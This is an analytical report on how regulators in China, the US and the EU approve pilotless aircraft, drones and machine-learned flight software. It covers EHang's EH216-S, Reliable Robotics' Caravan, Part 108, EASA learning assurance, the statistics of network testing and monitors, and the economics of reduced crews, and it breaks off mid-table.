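If two networks are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time and their outages are unrelated, both are unavailable at once 0.01 per cent of the time. An aircraft that needed human help once in 1,000 flight hours would then need it during a complete outage once in 10 million hours. If it always crashed without that help, the crash rate would be a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To meet the limit, it could need help no more than once in 100,000 hours. Real outages are often related, since a power cut or a hill can interrupt both networks, so the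 aircraft would have to need help even less often.

The ground control station takes the place of the cockpit. It must display the aircraft's important information, sound an alarm for serious faults, and let the remote crew see the cabin and talk to the passengers. If someone on the ground flies the aircraft manually, the system must keep their commands within the aircraft's flight limits.

The CAAC also requires the applicant to determine the minimum remote crew from the crew's workload, much as Appendix D to Part 25 does for a cockpit. The workload includes monitoring the aircraft, making command decisions and handling emergencies such as a lost link or an incapacitated colleague. Neither standard sets a maximum workload. Incapacitation is less dangerous in a remote crew, because the aircraft can keep flying while another person takes over.

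It is less clear who is in command. The special conditions count everyone who directly takes part in the operation as remote crew. Where several people or stations are involved, the applicant must define each one's authority and decide whose commands take priority. Unlike the US rule, the special conditions do not make one person responsible for the whole flight, so the operating rules or the operator's procedures have to do that.

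### How much the person on the ground does

Companies often use "autonomous" for quite different arrangements, and each needs different evidence:

| Arrangement | Job of the person on the ground | Main thing to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Directs one aircraft throughout the flight | The link is fast and reliable, and the aircraft can manage without it for a while |
| One person supervising several aircraft | Watches them and steps in when one needs help | Calls for help are rare and seldom come together |
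| Autonomy without intervention | None during the flight | The aircraft can handle everything that a pilot would have handled |

A workload test based on averages would make supervising several aircraft look easier than it is, because it would miss the times when more than one needs attention. Suppose each aircraft needs its supervisor's attention 5 per cent of the time, at random. A supervisor with ten aircraft is busy about half the time on average, but two or more of them need attention at once 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for a supervisor with three. Real problems can also cluster, because one thunderstorm or network failure can affect every aircraft in the area.

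The EH216-S must fly its planned route by itself, but the remote crew can take manual control. The CAAC's special conditions allow one station to control several aircraft. The station must show clearly which aircraft the crew is controlling and warn of conflicting flight plans before take-off. The CAAC set no limit on how many aircraft one person can control.

### Reliable Robotics and the existing rules

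To limit the new questions that certification would raise, the Californian company Reliable Robotics decided to convert a proven aeroplane. Its founders reasoned that the FAA would then have to certify only their software and safety plans, not the airframe and engine (Fortune, 2020). They chose the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine cargo and passenger turboprop that the FAA approved in 1984. Their system controls the aircraft from taxi through take-off, cruise and landing to braking on the runway.

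Reliable Robotics wants a supplemental type certificate for its pilotless technology. The FAA first has to agree on the certification basis, the rules that the modified aircraft must meet. It agreed in August 2022, and AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2022) reported that approval was expected the following year.

In July 2023 the FAA accepted Reliable Robotics' certification plan, which sets out the rules, the means of compliance and the documents that the company must deliver, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics' Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*. This completed the third of the FAA's five certification stages, AIN (2023) reported. In February 2024 the company announced that the FAA had also accepted its means of compliance, through documents called issue papers (50SKYSHADES (2024)). These steps established what the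 company must prove, but it still had to produce the test results and analysis, and the FAA had to check them.

Working under existing rules therefore did not lead to quick approval. Nobody has published enough to show how much of the delay came from the FAA and how much from engineering or funding.

Reliable Robotics said its plan needs no special conditions or exemptions. This is possible partly because the first version keeps one pilot on board "for abnormal procedures", as AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported. The Caravan already flies with one pilot, so this approval would not reduce the crew. The pilot could still look out for traffic and take over if the system failed, so the FAA does not yet have to decide whether equipment can do either job alone.

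The company also avoids learned software in the aircraft. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, told the NBAA that "we don't use AI on the airplane" and that its algorithms will meet existing regulations.

Removing the pilot is a much larger step. According to FLYING Magazine, Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with nobody on board in December 2023. The flight showed that the system could work, but routine cargo flights require far more proof. The company would have to show that a remote crew can avoid other aircraft and cope with a lost link. Its rivals face the same problem. AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Plans* (2023) reported that Xwing was seeking approval for an automated Caravan as a large uncrewed aircraft, and that Merlin and the Canadian start-up Ribbit were also working on autonomous flight.

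### EHang's passenger aircraft

EHang needed far more new rules, but China approved its design sooner. The CAAC accepted the application in January 2021, issued the special conditions 13 months later, and granted the type certificate on 13 October 2023. The process took just under 33 months. According to AIN's *China Issues the World's First eVTOL Aircraft Type Certificate* (2023), the CAAC had given EHang a lot of freedom to test in several places, including in public demonstrations with passengers on board.

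The special conditions grade failures in the same terms as the American rules but do not define those terms numerically, and the CAAC must approve the means of compliance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "extremely improbable" meant one in a billion hours, as it does for an American airliner.

EHang said the tests covered structural strength, crashworthiness, fire resistance, toxic gases, data links, ground stations, electromagnetic interference and flight performance (Inside Unmanned Systems, *China's Civil Aviation Administration Grants Type Certificate to EHang*). The company counted more than 500 specific test items (AIN, 2023). The list is sensible, but it does not show how demanding the tests were, and the results came from the company.

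#### Limits on where it may fly

The CAAC allows the EH216-S to fly only in daylight, in segregated, uncontrolled airspace and over sparsely populated areas, according to a summary in Webull's *EHang publishes 2025 annual report on Form 20-F* (2026). Segregated airspace keeps other traffic away, which largely compensates for the absence of crewed aircraft from the detect-and-avoid requirement. The population limit reduces the number of people on the ground a crash could kill. These restrictions make the approval easier to defend, but they also rule out most of the cross-city trips EHang promotes the aircraft for.

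#### Approval to fly, but not to sell tickets

In March 2025 the CAAC gave operating certificates to two companies that fly the EH216-S. They have flown only trials since then. EHang expected ticketed flights to begin in March 2026, according to Futu, a financial news site, but in August EHang was still waiting for approval.

In *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 吴 (2026) reported that EHang had withdrawn its revenue forecast for the year and that its chief executive, Hu Huazhi, blamed the delay in commercial approval on a serious accident in late June involving a crewed light-sport aircraft. Hu said the accident had made regulators more cautious across the industry. An accident to a different kind of aircraft, with a pilot on board, provides little evidence about the EH216-S, so it would be a weak reason to delay approval.

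The CAAC also certified the design before it had issued training requirements for remote pilots of large uncrewed aircraft. It issued them 31 months later, in May 2026. EHang (2026) said in June that it would start its own training programme once the CAAC approved it. A regulator has good reason to settle ground crew training before ticket sales to the public begin.

The flight record is encouraging but short. An EHang executive told 闫 (2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*) that the Hefei operation has completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights. EHang counts nearly 100,000 safe flights by all EH216 aircraft. At ten minutes each, those flights would total about 16,700 hours. Even if none had an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as one in 5,600 hours. The CAAC therefore has to rely mostly on design analysis and tests, as it would for an airliner.

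The Chinese certificate does not permit passenger services in the US or the EU. The FAA or EASA would have to validate it against its own requirements, which would include reviewing the CAAC's evidence and judging whether the special conditions were strict enough for its own airspace. Neither agency had approved the EH216-S for such services. In its June 2026 account of its work abroad, EHang reported demonstration flights in Mexico and efforts to win approval in Thailand, but did not mention an application to the FAA or EASA.

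### Part 108 and routine drone flights

Small drones carry no one, so the danger is to people on the ground and in other aircraft. Under the FAA's Part 107, in force since 2016, most commercial operators must keep a drone within sight unless the FAA grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. To get a waiver, each company must make its own case that its flights are safe.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would permit drones of up to 1,320 pounds, 24 times the limit in Part 107 (AirData). Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The drones could not carry people (DLA Piper, 2025).

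The proposed Part 108 would make organisations, rather than individual pilots, responsible for safety. Part 107 licenses the person who flies the drone, whereas under Part 108 the FAA would approve the operator, through a permit or, for riskier work, a certificate. The operator would appoint a supervisor, who would be responsible for its flights, and coordinators, who would watch over them, and none of them would need a pilot's licence. Instead of obtaining a type certificate, the manufacturer would declare that the drone meets industry standards the FAA accepts.

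This approach suits aircraft that mostly fly themselves, because skill at the controls matters less than good software, maintenance and procedures. But it relies heavily on manufacturers' own declarations. The largest drones would weigh almost as much as an EH216-S, and one that fell on a street could kill people. The FAA could compensate by checking the declarations thoroughly and limiting heavy drones to areas with few people.

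#### Which aircraft gives way

The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, the controlled airspace around busier airports, and the most densely populated areas.

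The rule would make detect-and-avoid systems much cheaper. A drone can pick up a position broadcast with a simple receiver, but it needs cameras, microphones or radar to find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. Few crewed aircraft fly below 400 feet, and their owners could avoid the problem by installing a transmitter.

A duty to give way to drones is flawed because pilots can give way only to something they can see. A small drone is hard to spot from a moving cockpit, and a helicopter or crop-spraying pilot at low altitude is already busy avoiding wires and trees. The duty could leave nobody avoiding a collision, while making the crewed pilot legally at fault. Requiring position broadcasts at low altitude would be a safer way to get the same benefit, though some owners would object to the cost.

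The FAA reopened public comment on this issue in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

#### Deadlines

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 required a proposal by September 2024, and the agency issued it almost eleven months late. The agency also missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that President Trump had set by executive order for the final rule, according to DroneXL (2026). The Act's deadline for the final rule was 7 December 2026.

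On 10 July, the FAA sent the final text of Part 108 to the White House office that reviews regulations (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). AirData notes that such reviews can take up to 90 days, but Ryan reported on 3 December, 146 days after the submission, that this one was continuing. Flights under the rule will not start as soon as it is published, because operators will still need approvals and manufacturers will need accepted standards.

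### Drone categories in the EU and a pilotless air taxi in the US

The EU already has a general framework for flights beyond the operator's sight. Its drone regulation, 2019/947, has applied since the end of 2020 and sorts flights by risk:

| Category | Typical flights | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Drones under 25 kg, within sight and below 120 metres | No prior approval, but must follow fixed limits |
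| Specific | Flights beyond sight, or with heavier drones | Usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment |
| Certified | Carrying people or dangerous goods | Certified aircraft and operator, and a licensed remote pilot where one is needed |

In the specific category, operators usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. They grade the danger to people on the ground according to the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the danger to other aircraft according to the airspace the drone will use. The two grades together determine which of six levels applies, and at higher levels the operator must provide stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the organisation. An operator can lower a grade by changing the flight, for example by keeping it over farmland.

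This approach matches the amount of proof required to the danger better than a single rule for all drones would. However, national authorities must judge many operations separately, and they may judge them differently. Part 108 would fix more of the conditions in advance, which should be quicker for ordinary deliveries but less flexible for unusual ones.

Pilotless passenger aircraft have no easy route to approval in the US or the EU. Part 108 excludes them, and the EU puts them in its certified category, where the manufacturer needs a full certificate. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is trying to certify one in the US. The four-seat electric aircraft it unveiled in 2022 would fly itself, with people on the ground each supervising several aircraft.

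Joby and Archer, two of Wisk's American rivals, plan to carry a pilot at first. This leaves fewer seats to sell, but it lets them collect evidence about the aircraft before they have to prove that it doesn't need a pilot. Wisk would have to prove the aircraft and its autonomy at the same time, in airspace shared with other traffic. Cargo is an easier place to start because it puts no passengers at risk. In August 2026 the FAA, the manufacturer Elroy Air and the state of Louisiana completed a remotely piloted cargo demonstration (AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026)).

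### What each route demands and how long it takes

| Route | Main evidence | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Robotics' Caravan | Tests and analysis of the automation under existing aeroplane rules, with a pilot on board | 18 months from the agreed list of rules (August 2022) to accepted means of compliance (February 2024) |
| EHang EH216-S | Tests and analysis of the aircraft, links and ground station under special conditions | 33 months to a type certificate, 50 to operating certificates, and no ticket sales after 67 |
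| Part 108 drones | The manufacturer's declaration and the FAA's approval of the operator | Rulemaking began more than four years before the August 2025 proposal, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* |
| EU specific category | The operator's risk assessment, with stronger evidence for riskier flights | Rules in use since the end of 2020 |

The times are not directly comparable because the routes lead to different permissions. EHang got approval for a new aircraft faster than the FAA could write a general rule for drones, but the CAAC had to consider only one design in airspace without other traffic. The FAA's rule has to work for thousands of operators who share low altitudes with helicopters, crop sprayers and private aeroplanes.

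Limiting early flights to empty airspace lets a regulator approve an aircraft before detect and avoid is fully proven. But these flights provide almost no evidence about avoiding other traffic, however many an operator completes. Doubling EHang's flights in Hefei, for example, would do little to show that the EH216-S can safely share the sky with a helicopter whose pilot does not know it is there.

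## Rules for systems that learn from data

Reliable Robotics keeps learned software out of its automated Caravan so that it can use the existing approval process for flight software. A company building equipment that spots other aircraft through a camera will usually want a neural network, a program that a computer tunes on examples until its outputs match the right answers. The existing process cannot show that such a program is safe, and regulators are still working out what to add.

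### How ordinary flight software gets approval

For flight software, development assurance usually means following DO-178C, a standard that an international committee wrote and that both the FAA and EASA accept. Developers break the written requirements down until they are detailed enough to program from, then write the code. They keep records that link each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to its tests. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

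Developers base their tests on the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The minimum depends on the worst effect a fault could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, showing that each one can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
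| D | Minor | The main requirements, with no measurement of the code |

Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. One test, with the aircraft low and the gear up, runs every statement in the code. Level B requires a second test in which the warning stays silent, such as one with the aircraft high and the gear down. Both tests would pass even if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A would catch the mistake because it also requires one test that changes only the height and another that changes only the gear.

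### Why a trained network does not fit

Developers can specify what a neural network should achieve, but nobody writes the rules it follows to achieve it. Training sets thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, and no one can link an individual weight to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measuring code coverage is pointless. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can exercise 100 per cent of the code.

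Once training stops, a typical neural network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but it is hard to know what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. An engineer can read the landing-gear rule and know that it works at 350 feet, at 499 feet and at every height in between without testing each one. A network could pass tests at 350 and 499 feet and still fail at 420. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, as quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

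### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, with evidence that the trained system performs well enough and copes with new inputs. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds another V before this one, forming a W. Developers go from requirements through data and training to tests of the trained model, then turn the model into aircraft software and test it again.

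A helicopter weight estimator provides a worked example. Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them in flight, so crews rely on a pessimistic sum of airframe, crew, fuel and payload. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to estimate the weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken over about 12 seconds of take-off. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research agency ONERA, assumed that the function would need level C.

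#### Defining the operating conditions

The developer first states the conditions under which the system may operate, which EASA calls the operational design domain. Valot and colleagues gave each measurement a permitted range, which they can narrow where data are scarce or the model performs badly. If a measurement falls outside its range, the software marks the estimate as invalid.

EASA also wants evidence that the data has no gaps within the stated conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one method EASA suggests is to divide the conditions into blocks and check how much data each contains. Splitting each of 14 measurements into five bands gives 5¹⁴ blocks, or about 6.1 billion. A million take-offs would leave more than 99.9 per cent of them empty. Many of the empty blocks describe impossible flights,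 but the developer has to show which ones.

#### Collecting the data

The data must be accurate, correctly labelled and typical of the conditions in which the system will work. Developers keep separate sets for training and testing, because a network can score well on examples it has already seen without having learned to handle new ones. Two take-offs by the same helicopter on the same day may be almost identical, so putting one in each set would make the test too easy.

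Gaps in the data can cause safety problems. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than others. The designer would have to show that it works for all pilots. A monitor that detects incapacitation in a lone airline pilot would need the same evidence.

#### Training

Developers train the model on the ground and then freeze it. They record how they produced each version so they can trace a fault to the data or the training run. EASA prefers to rely on tests of the frozen model rather than on the training process. A developer who wants the process to count as evidence must also show that the training tools are reliable.

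#### Testing on new cases

Valot and colleagues set statistical requirements because nobody can state the correct output for every input. The average error on unseen test data must be below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. The test set must be large enough to give 99 per cent confidence that the average error over all flights is within 5 per cent of the measured figure, which raises the worst acceptable average to 3.15 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 1,500 independent take-offs would be enough.

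But a model with a low average error can still make large errors. On the same assumption, a model that barely passed would be wrong by more than 10 per cent of the maximum weight on about one take-off in 130. For a five-tonne helicopter, that is half a tonne. If large errors are the dangerous ones, the developer needs a separate limit on them.

EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a model could perform on new data than in tests. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA acknowledges that the theoretical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. In practice, developers have to rely heavily on testing.

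#### Moving the model to the aircraft

Developers train models on powerful machines that may round numbers differently from the older, slower computers on aircraft. Valot and colleagues required the aircraft version's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. They replaced two mathematical functions in the network, one slow to compute and the other with no upper limit, with simple ones that cut values off at fixed limits. They also required the model to run in less than a millisecond.

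The weights were stored separately from the code so that Airbus could retrain the model without changing the program. The new weights would still need testing, because they determine how the model behaves.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

DO-178C uses letters to grade the seriousness of a fault, and EASA also has numbered levels for how much authority the AI has. Three levels cover systems that people use directly, and Level 0 covers background analysis that isn't linked to a decision. The sub-levels in the table come from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in a training-industry publication, and the examples are illustrative.

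| Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Assists a person with information (1A) or a decision (1B) | Suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2A and 2B | Cooperates (2A) or collaborates (2B) with a person who oversees it | Flies a diversion while the pilot supervises |
| 3A | Acts by itself, but a person can override it | Flies a cargo aircraft that someone on the ground can redirect |
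| 3B | Acts by itself, and nobody can override it | Flies with no human control |

EASA has extended its guidance one level at a time through a series of concept papers. The first covered Level 1 (Aviation Today, 2021), and the second, in March 2024, added Level 2. On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue that reaches Level 3, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal also covers symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning is harder to test because there may be no list of correct answers to check the system against.

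Concept papers are guidance, but EASA can apply their content to an individual project through special conditions. The agency published its first proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI by risk. It sets standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, and would at first limit how critical an AI system's function can be. It would also bar safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers would have to retrain them on the ground and introduce each update through a controlled process.

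The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA is less absolute. It asks for explanations that suit the user and expects extra safety measures where a model cannot be fully understood. This approach is reasonable because an explanation helps a pilot decide whether to follow advice but does not prove that the advice is right.

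Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

Approvals for the higher levels may be much further away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050.

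### The American approach and the joint standard

EASA started with general guidance, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. The FAA first released its AI roadmap in August 2024, setting out principles and plans but no binding requirements (FAA, 2024). Its main principle is to use existing safety rules except where they prove inadequate, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and would need different methods of assurance.

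The FAA's roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, stating that it "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". The reason is that when equipment takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for doing it properly moves to the designer. A pilot who thinks of the equipment as a colleague may also expect it to fail the way a person would.

The FAA's approach has already produced one agreement. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the company and the agency recorded an agreed means of compliance in an FAA issue paper. The network had to meet the same standard as conventional software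 at that level. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the project as a success.

An agreement of this kind can come faster than a general rule, but it helps the next company less. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish more detailed papers for common uses. A newer American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers research from 2021 to 2024 and evaluates methods of checking AI systems. Because it is a study, an applicant cannot treat it as an accepted means of compliance.

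A common standard could bring the two approaches together. Since 2019, the industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been working on a document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software, so that a company could prepare one set of evidence for both regulators. The first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and only up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

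The target date for ARP6983 / ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. An older EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed for June 2026, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The page also lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

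The regulators also want different things from the standard. EASA needs it soon to support its own rulemaking. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to state, for example, how large the model's errors are, how confident they are in that figure and how much small changes in the input affect the output. Evidence about the process is also useful, but the 737 MAX suggests why the FAA is right to insist on evidence about the product. Boeing followed much of the required process, and the finished system still had a dangerous flaw.

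### From an error rate to a failure probability

The limit at level C is easier to understand when a network's test score has to meet the required probabilities. Suppose a pilotless aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to detect other aircraft on a collision course. Suppose also that such an encounter happens once in 1,000 flight hours (an invented figure), and that the two aircraft collide if the network misses the other one.

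In a test of 10,000 encounters, the network misses two, a rate of 1 in 5,000. The expected collision rate is then

1/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 5 million hours.

That rate is 200 times the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Because the test had only two misses, the true rate could plausibly be three times as high.

To meet the limit, the network could miss only one encounter in a million. Without any other evidence, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million encounters with no misses. The table gives the number of error-free tests that each grade of failure would need. The last column assumes a function for which one wrong output in any second causes the failure:

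| Failure condition | Limit per hour | Needed once in 1,000 hours | Needed every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 1 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30,000 | 100 billion |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 million | 10 trillion |

The last column is pessimistic, because one bad second rarely causes an accident. But errors in successive seconds are seldom independent. A network that fails to recognise a white glider against a cloud may keep failing until the two aircraft meet, so another look a moment later adds little protection.

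The tests must also resemble real encounters. Three million simulated encounters are weak evidence if the simulator leaves out conditions such as low sun or dirt on the lens.

### What a monitor adds

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches for signs that the network's answer may be wrong while the system operates, and then switches to a backup or alerts someone. Suppose a monitor in the example detects when the camera is unreliable and hands over to radar. If this catches 199 of every 200 encounters that the network would have missed, the combined system misses one in a million, which exactly meets the limit.

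That calculation assumes that the monitor fails no more often on the network's hardest cases than on any others. If the two learned from the same images, neither may ever have seen a glider. The network misses it, and the monitor raises no alarm because the picture looks normal. The effect on the total depends on how many of the network's misses have a cause that also defeats the monitor:

| Share of misses that defeat both | Combined misses | Collision rate compared with the limit |
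|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | Equal |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 330,000 | 3 times too high |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times too high |
| 20 per cent | 1 in 24,500 | 41 times too high |

If 5 per cent of the system's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, the rate would be ten times too high even if the monitor caught all the others. Improving the monitor in other ways would hardly help, so the designer has to remove the shared cause.

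Proving the monitor by testing alone takes as many encounters as testing the whole system directly. Showing that it catches 199 of 200 misses requires it to catch about 600 in a row, and at one miss per 5,000 encounters, the developer needs 3 million encounters to collect them. A monitor saves effort when engineers can analyse how it works, for example because it follows written rules and can go through DO-178C, or because it uses radar, which fails for different physical reasons from a camera.

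In the helicopter project, ordinary software can check whether each measurement is within its range. But 14 measurements can all be within their ranges and still form a combination that was absent from the network's training data. Valot and colleagues planned a second monitor to detect unfamiliar combinations, but this monitor is itself a learned model, trained without labelled examples. The draft of ED-324 does not cover that kind of learning, so the monitor would have no agreed standard.

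Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly rejects the network's answer in one encounter in 100, the backup must handle 50 times as many encounters as the network would have missed, so the backup itself needs to perform well.

### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

Developers can avoid this statistical problem if they know the right answer for every input. ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance by scoring each possible instruction in each situation. Even a reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while Christensen and colleagues cite a current flight computer with 512 MB.

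A team at the German Aerospace Centre trained small neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of the table. They then compared the networks with the table in every situation it lists and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. They call these stored corrections a safety net. In use, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the table and looks it up in the safety net. If it finds no correction, it uses the network's answer.

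| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the same answer as the table in every listed situation. This is much stronger evidence than a test score, and it does not require anyone to understand the networks' weights, which number about 42,000 in each climb-and-descent network. The system took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per answer on a workstation, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second.

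The guarantee covers only agreement with the table at the listed points, not whether the table's advice is good or whether rounding to the nearest point is safe. The turning table has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, which would be 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding could then misplace an aircraft 20,000 feet away by about 1,600 feet sideways. The original tables avoid rounding by blending the scores of neighbouring points. Earlier work on a safety net proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach.

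The tables are also much simpler than the real system. In the turning version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full-size turning table would need about 1.2 billion situations instead of 53,792, so the memory figures do not apply to a real product.

The method will not work for a camera. Even a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white picture has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to check, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them. Safety nets suit functions that engineers can already specify completely but cannot fit into the aircraft's computer, and much of what a pilot does by eye cannot be specified completely.

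### Does an approval route exist?

Companies complain that they cannot get learned systems approved because regulators have no accepted way to judge them. The FAA partly agreed in 2024, acknowledging that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI and that uncertainty about acceptable methods was a barrier to adoption. The usual reply to the companies is that nobody has yet produced convincing evidence for the systems that regulators refuse.

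Frozen models whose failures would have only minor effects have a route to approval. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method for a level D function, and EASA can use special conditions. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that the agency's framework would allow a first Level 1 approval in 2025. Research projects have also fitted learned functions, such as one that reads runway signs, into the existing process up to level C. This route is slow and may require separate negotiations with each regulator.

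The argument against certifying systems that keep learning in service is convincing. If a model changes after approval, the developer's test evidence no longer describes it. Aircraft of the same type could also start to behave differently from one another. Developers lose little by keeping the model fixed in service, because they can still collect data, retrain on the ground and submit the new version for approval.

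The hardest cases are frozen but opaque networks whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The test numbers above support caution, particularly for functions in constant use, but regulators have not said what evidence would be enough. An applicant whose network handled 3 million test encounters without a miss would have no published standard for judging whether the encounters were realistic, or whether the network and its monitor shared a weakness.

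Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's initial policy will not accept a learned component at level A or B, and does not automatically lower a component's level for being a small part of a larger system. This would exclude a safety net for any function at those levels, even if the developer had checked every possible input. A better policy would judge such designs on their evidence and keep the ban for networks whose only evidence is a test score. EASA expects to revisit the restriction as methods improve, and exhaustively checked networks would be a sensible place to start.

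## The arguments for and against faster approval

Even if regulators settled how to test software that learns from data, they would still have to decide whether to let it do a pilot's job. Supporters of faster approval point to the cost of pilots, the accidents they cause and the slow arrival of new safety equipment. Pilots' unions reply that having two people in the cockpit is the main reason airline flying is so safe. Both sides have money at stake, so their figures need checking.

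### What a smaller crew would save

In early 2022 Airbus pitched two new freighters to the cargo airline FedEx under the name Project Morgan, according to ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), which draws on reporting by Aviation Week. The A350 freighter would enter service in 2026 with one pilot alone during cruise. The smaller A321 freighter would start with two pilots in 2027, and Airbus aimed for full single-pilot flights by 2030. Airbus has since backed away from that timetable.

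ALPA conceded in *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019) that smaller crews would save airlines money on salaries and benefits, but argued that some, if not most, of the saving would go on cockpit equipment, ground stations, remote pilots and certification. It gave no amounts. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (eMCO), a 2025 paper for ICAO, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) predicted that eMCO would raise airlines' costs, also without giving figures. That is hard to believe, since an airline that expected higher costs would have no reason to adopt it.

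Elsewhere, the union campaign assumes that the savings are real. In March 2025, ALPA (2025) warned that foreign flights with fewer than two pilots would put the US at "an enormous competitive disadvantage", which makes sense only if those flights are cheaper.

If an airliner has one pilot on board for the whole flight, the saving depends on how many aircraft each pilot on the ground can support. Suppose an airliner flies 4,000 hours a year, and a pilot flies 800 hours and costs $300,000 a year (all invented figures). Each cockpit seat then needs five pilots, who cost $1.5 million a year. Suppose also that ground pilots cost the same per hour, and that each aircraft needs help 5 per cent of the time, at random.

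| Aircraft per ground pilot | Ground pilot cost per aircraft | Saving per aircraft, before equipment and certification | Time when two or more aircraft need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
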